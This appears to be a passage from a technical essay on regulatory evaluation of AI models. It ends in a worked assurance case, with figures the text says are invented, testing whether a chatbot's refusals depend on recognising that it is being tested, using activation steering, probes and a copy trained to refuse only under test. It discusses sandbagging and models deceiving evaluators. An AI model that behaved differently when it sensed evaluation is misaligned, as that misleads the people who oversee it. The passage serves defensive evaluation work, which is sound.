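Developers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. For models that could pose the most serious risks, the code requires state-of-the-art evaluations. Its examples include benchmarks, attempts by experts to provoke harmful behaviour, and studies of models with planted flaws. Developers must also reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by sandbagging. The code permits experiments on activations, which could help with this, but does not require them.

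International testing standards take a similar approach. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 guide to testing AI systems, describes neuron coverage and sign-sign coverage, criteria that software engineers developed for image classifiers. The ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural network robustness covers statistical tests and formal proofs. Both include methods that use a network's internals, but neither requires a tester to change an activation and measure the effect.

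General requirements like these do not specify which experiment would satisfy them. Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a 2024 certification scheme meant to close this gap in *AI Assessment in Practice*. They analysed 38 laws, standards and guidelines and turned them into objectives. Each objective has one or more means of compliance, which can be a process, a document or a technical method. For example, to meet the objective of defining performance metrics, the developer must choose suitable metrics for each task, state the performance expected on different datasets, and justify the choice.

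| Area | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Security | 5 | 17 |

Forster and colleagues identified 95 technical methods and selected 50 for testing. They tried the scheme on two image systems, one for classifying skin lesions and one for detecting vehicles on construction sites. They expect language models to need new requirements and methods. They also warn that researchers developed most of the available tools without regulation in mind, so it is unclear whether the tools suit compliance checks.

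A causal experiment would fit into such a scheme if someone wrote an objective for it, such as showing that the results of a safety test do not depend on the model recognising the test. The means of compliance would be to report the results with and without suppressing that recognition, along with controls, and the technical method would be steering.

### An assurance case for refusals

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some property. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and lists the doubts that could defeat the argument. Engineers have long used assurance cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a similar structure. It starts with specific ways the model could cause harm, then gives evidence about the model's training and abilities, including its ability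 to keep secrets.

Suppose a chatbot refuses 99 percent of the harmful requests in a release test, and the developer wants to claim that these refusals do not depend on noticing the test. The claim needs a number, because hardly any intervention leaves every answer unchanged. The developer decides in advance that a change of less than 2 percentage points in either direction is acceptable. The estimand is

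θ = E[R(x) − R(x, a → a − αv)],

where R is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it does not, and x is a request from the release test. The first term comes from a normal run and the second from a run with suppression.

Averaging over all requests can hide an effect. If the model recognises the test in only 10 percent of requests, and suppression lowers the refusal rate on those by 15 percentage points, the overall refusal rate falls by only 1.5 points. The developer therefore uses only requests for which a separate probe indicates awareness, and finds 3,000 of them.

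The intervention is to suppress each of five directions, chosen beforehand using other prompts. The developer also fixes the strength α beforehand and uses the same random numbers in both runs. All the results that follow are invented. With the most harmful direction suppressed, 36 refusals become compliance and 6 cases of compliance become refusals. The net fall is 30 in 3,000, or 1.0 percentage point. The standard error for such paired results is

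√(36 + 6 − 30²/3,000) / 3,000 = 0.0022,

or 0.22 points. With the Bonferroni correction for five directions, each interval needs 99 percent confidence. The interval is then 1.0 ± 2.58 × 0.22, or about 0.4 to 1.6 points, which is within the 2-point limit.

That result would mean little if the suppression did not work, or if it affected something else. The case therefore needs more evidence.

| What the developer must show | Experiment | Invented result |
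|---|---|---|
| Suppression removes the awareness | Count answers that mention a test, and apply a probe that does not use the suppressed directions | Mentions fall from 60 to 2 percent, and the probe finds awareness in 4 percent of runs |
| The experiment can detect dependence | Train a copy of the model to refuse only when it recognises a test, then suppress the same directions | The copy's refusals fall from 99 to 12 percent |
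| The result is not a side effect | Ask the model to label requests as harmful or harmless during suppression | Accuracy changes from 97 to 96 percent |
| Any change of similar size would not do the same | Subtract 20 random directions, each matched in length to the suppressed one | Refusals change by at most 0.2 points |

The trained copy is the most important control. Without it, a developer who finds no dependence on awareness cannot tell whether the model has none or the experiment is unable to detect it. The control is not conclusive, however, because the copy may represent tests differently from the original.

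Garbled answers could overturn the result. Suppose suppression garbles 30 of the 3,000 answers, and the developer counts them as refusals because they contain nothing harmful. If the model would have complied in all 30 cases, the fall in refusals doubles to 2.0 points and the claim fails. The developer should report how many answers were garbled and calculate the result as if the model would have complied in every such case.

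The intervention itself may also mislead, because the model may represent tests in directions that nobody has found, later layers may compensate for the suppression, or the altered activations may trigger a pathway that the model does not normally use. The developer can help address all three problems without changing the activations, by rewriting the requests to look less like tests and seeing whether refusals change. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that in open-weight models, awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was, so adding realistic details may not be enough. Given Hsu and Arnesen's findings, the developer should also vary the apparent purpose of the requests.

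Finally, the developer should read the 36 requests that the model refused only when the directions were intact. If the 3,000 requests covered 30 topics equally and all 36 were about one topic, such as making poisons, refusals on that topic would have fallen by about 36 percentage points, although the average fell by only 1. The developer would then have to exclude that topic from the claim, and could not use the model's refusals in the release test as evidence that it will refuse such requests from users.
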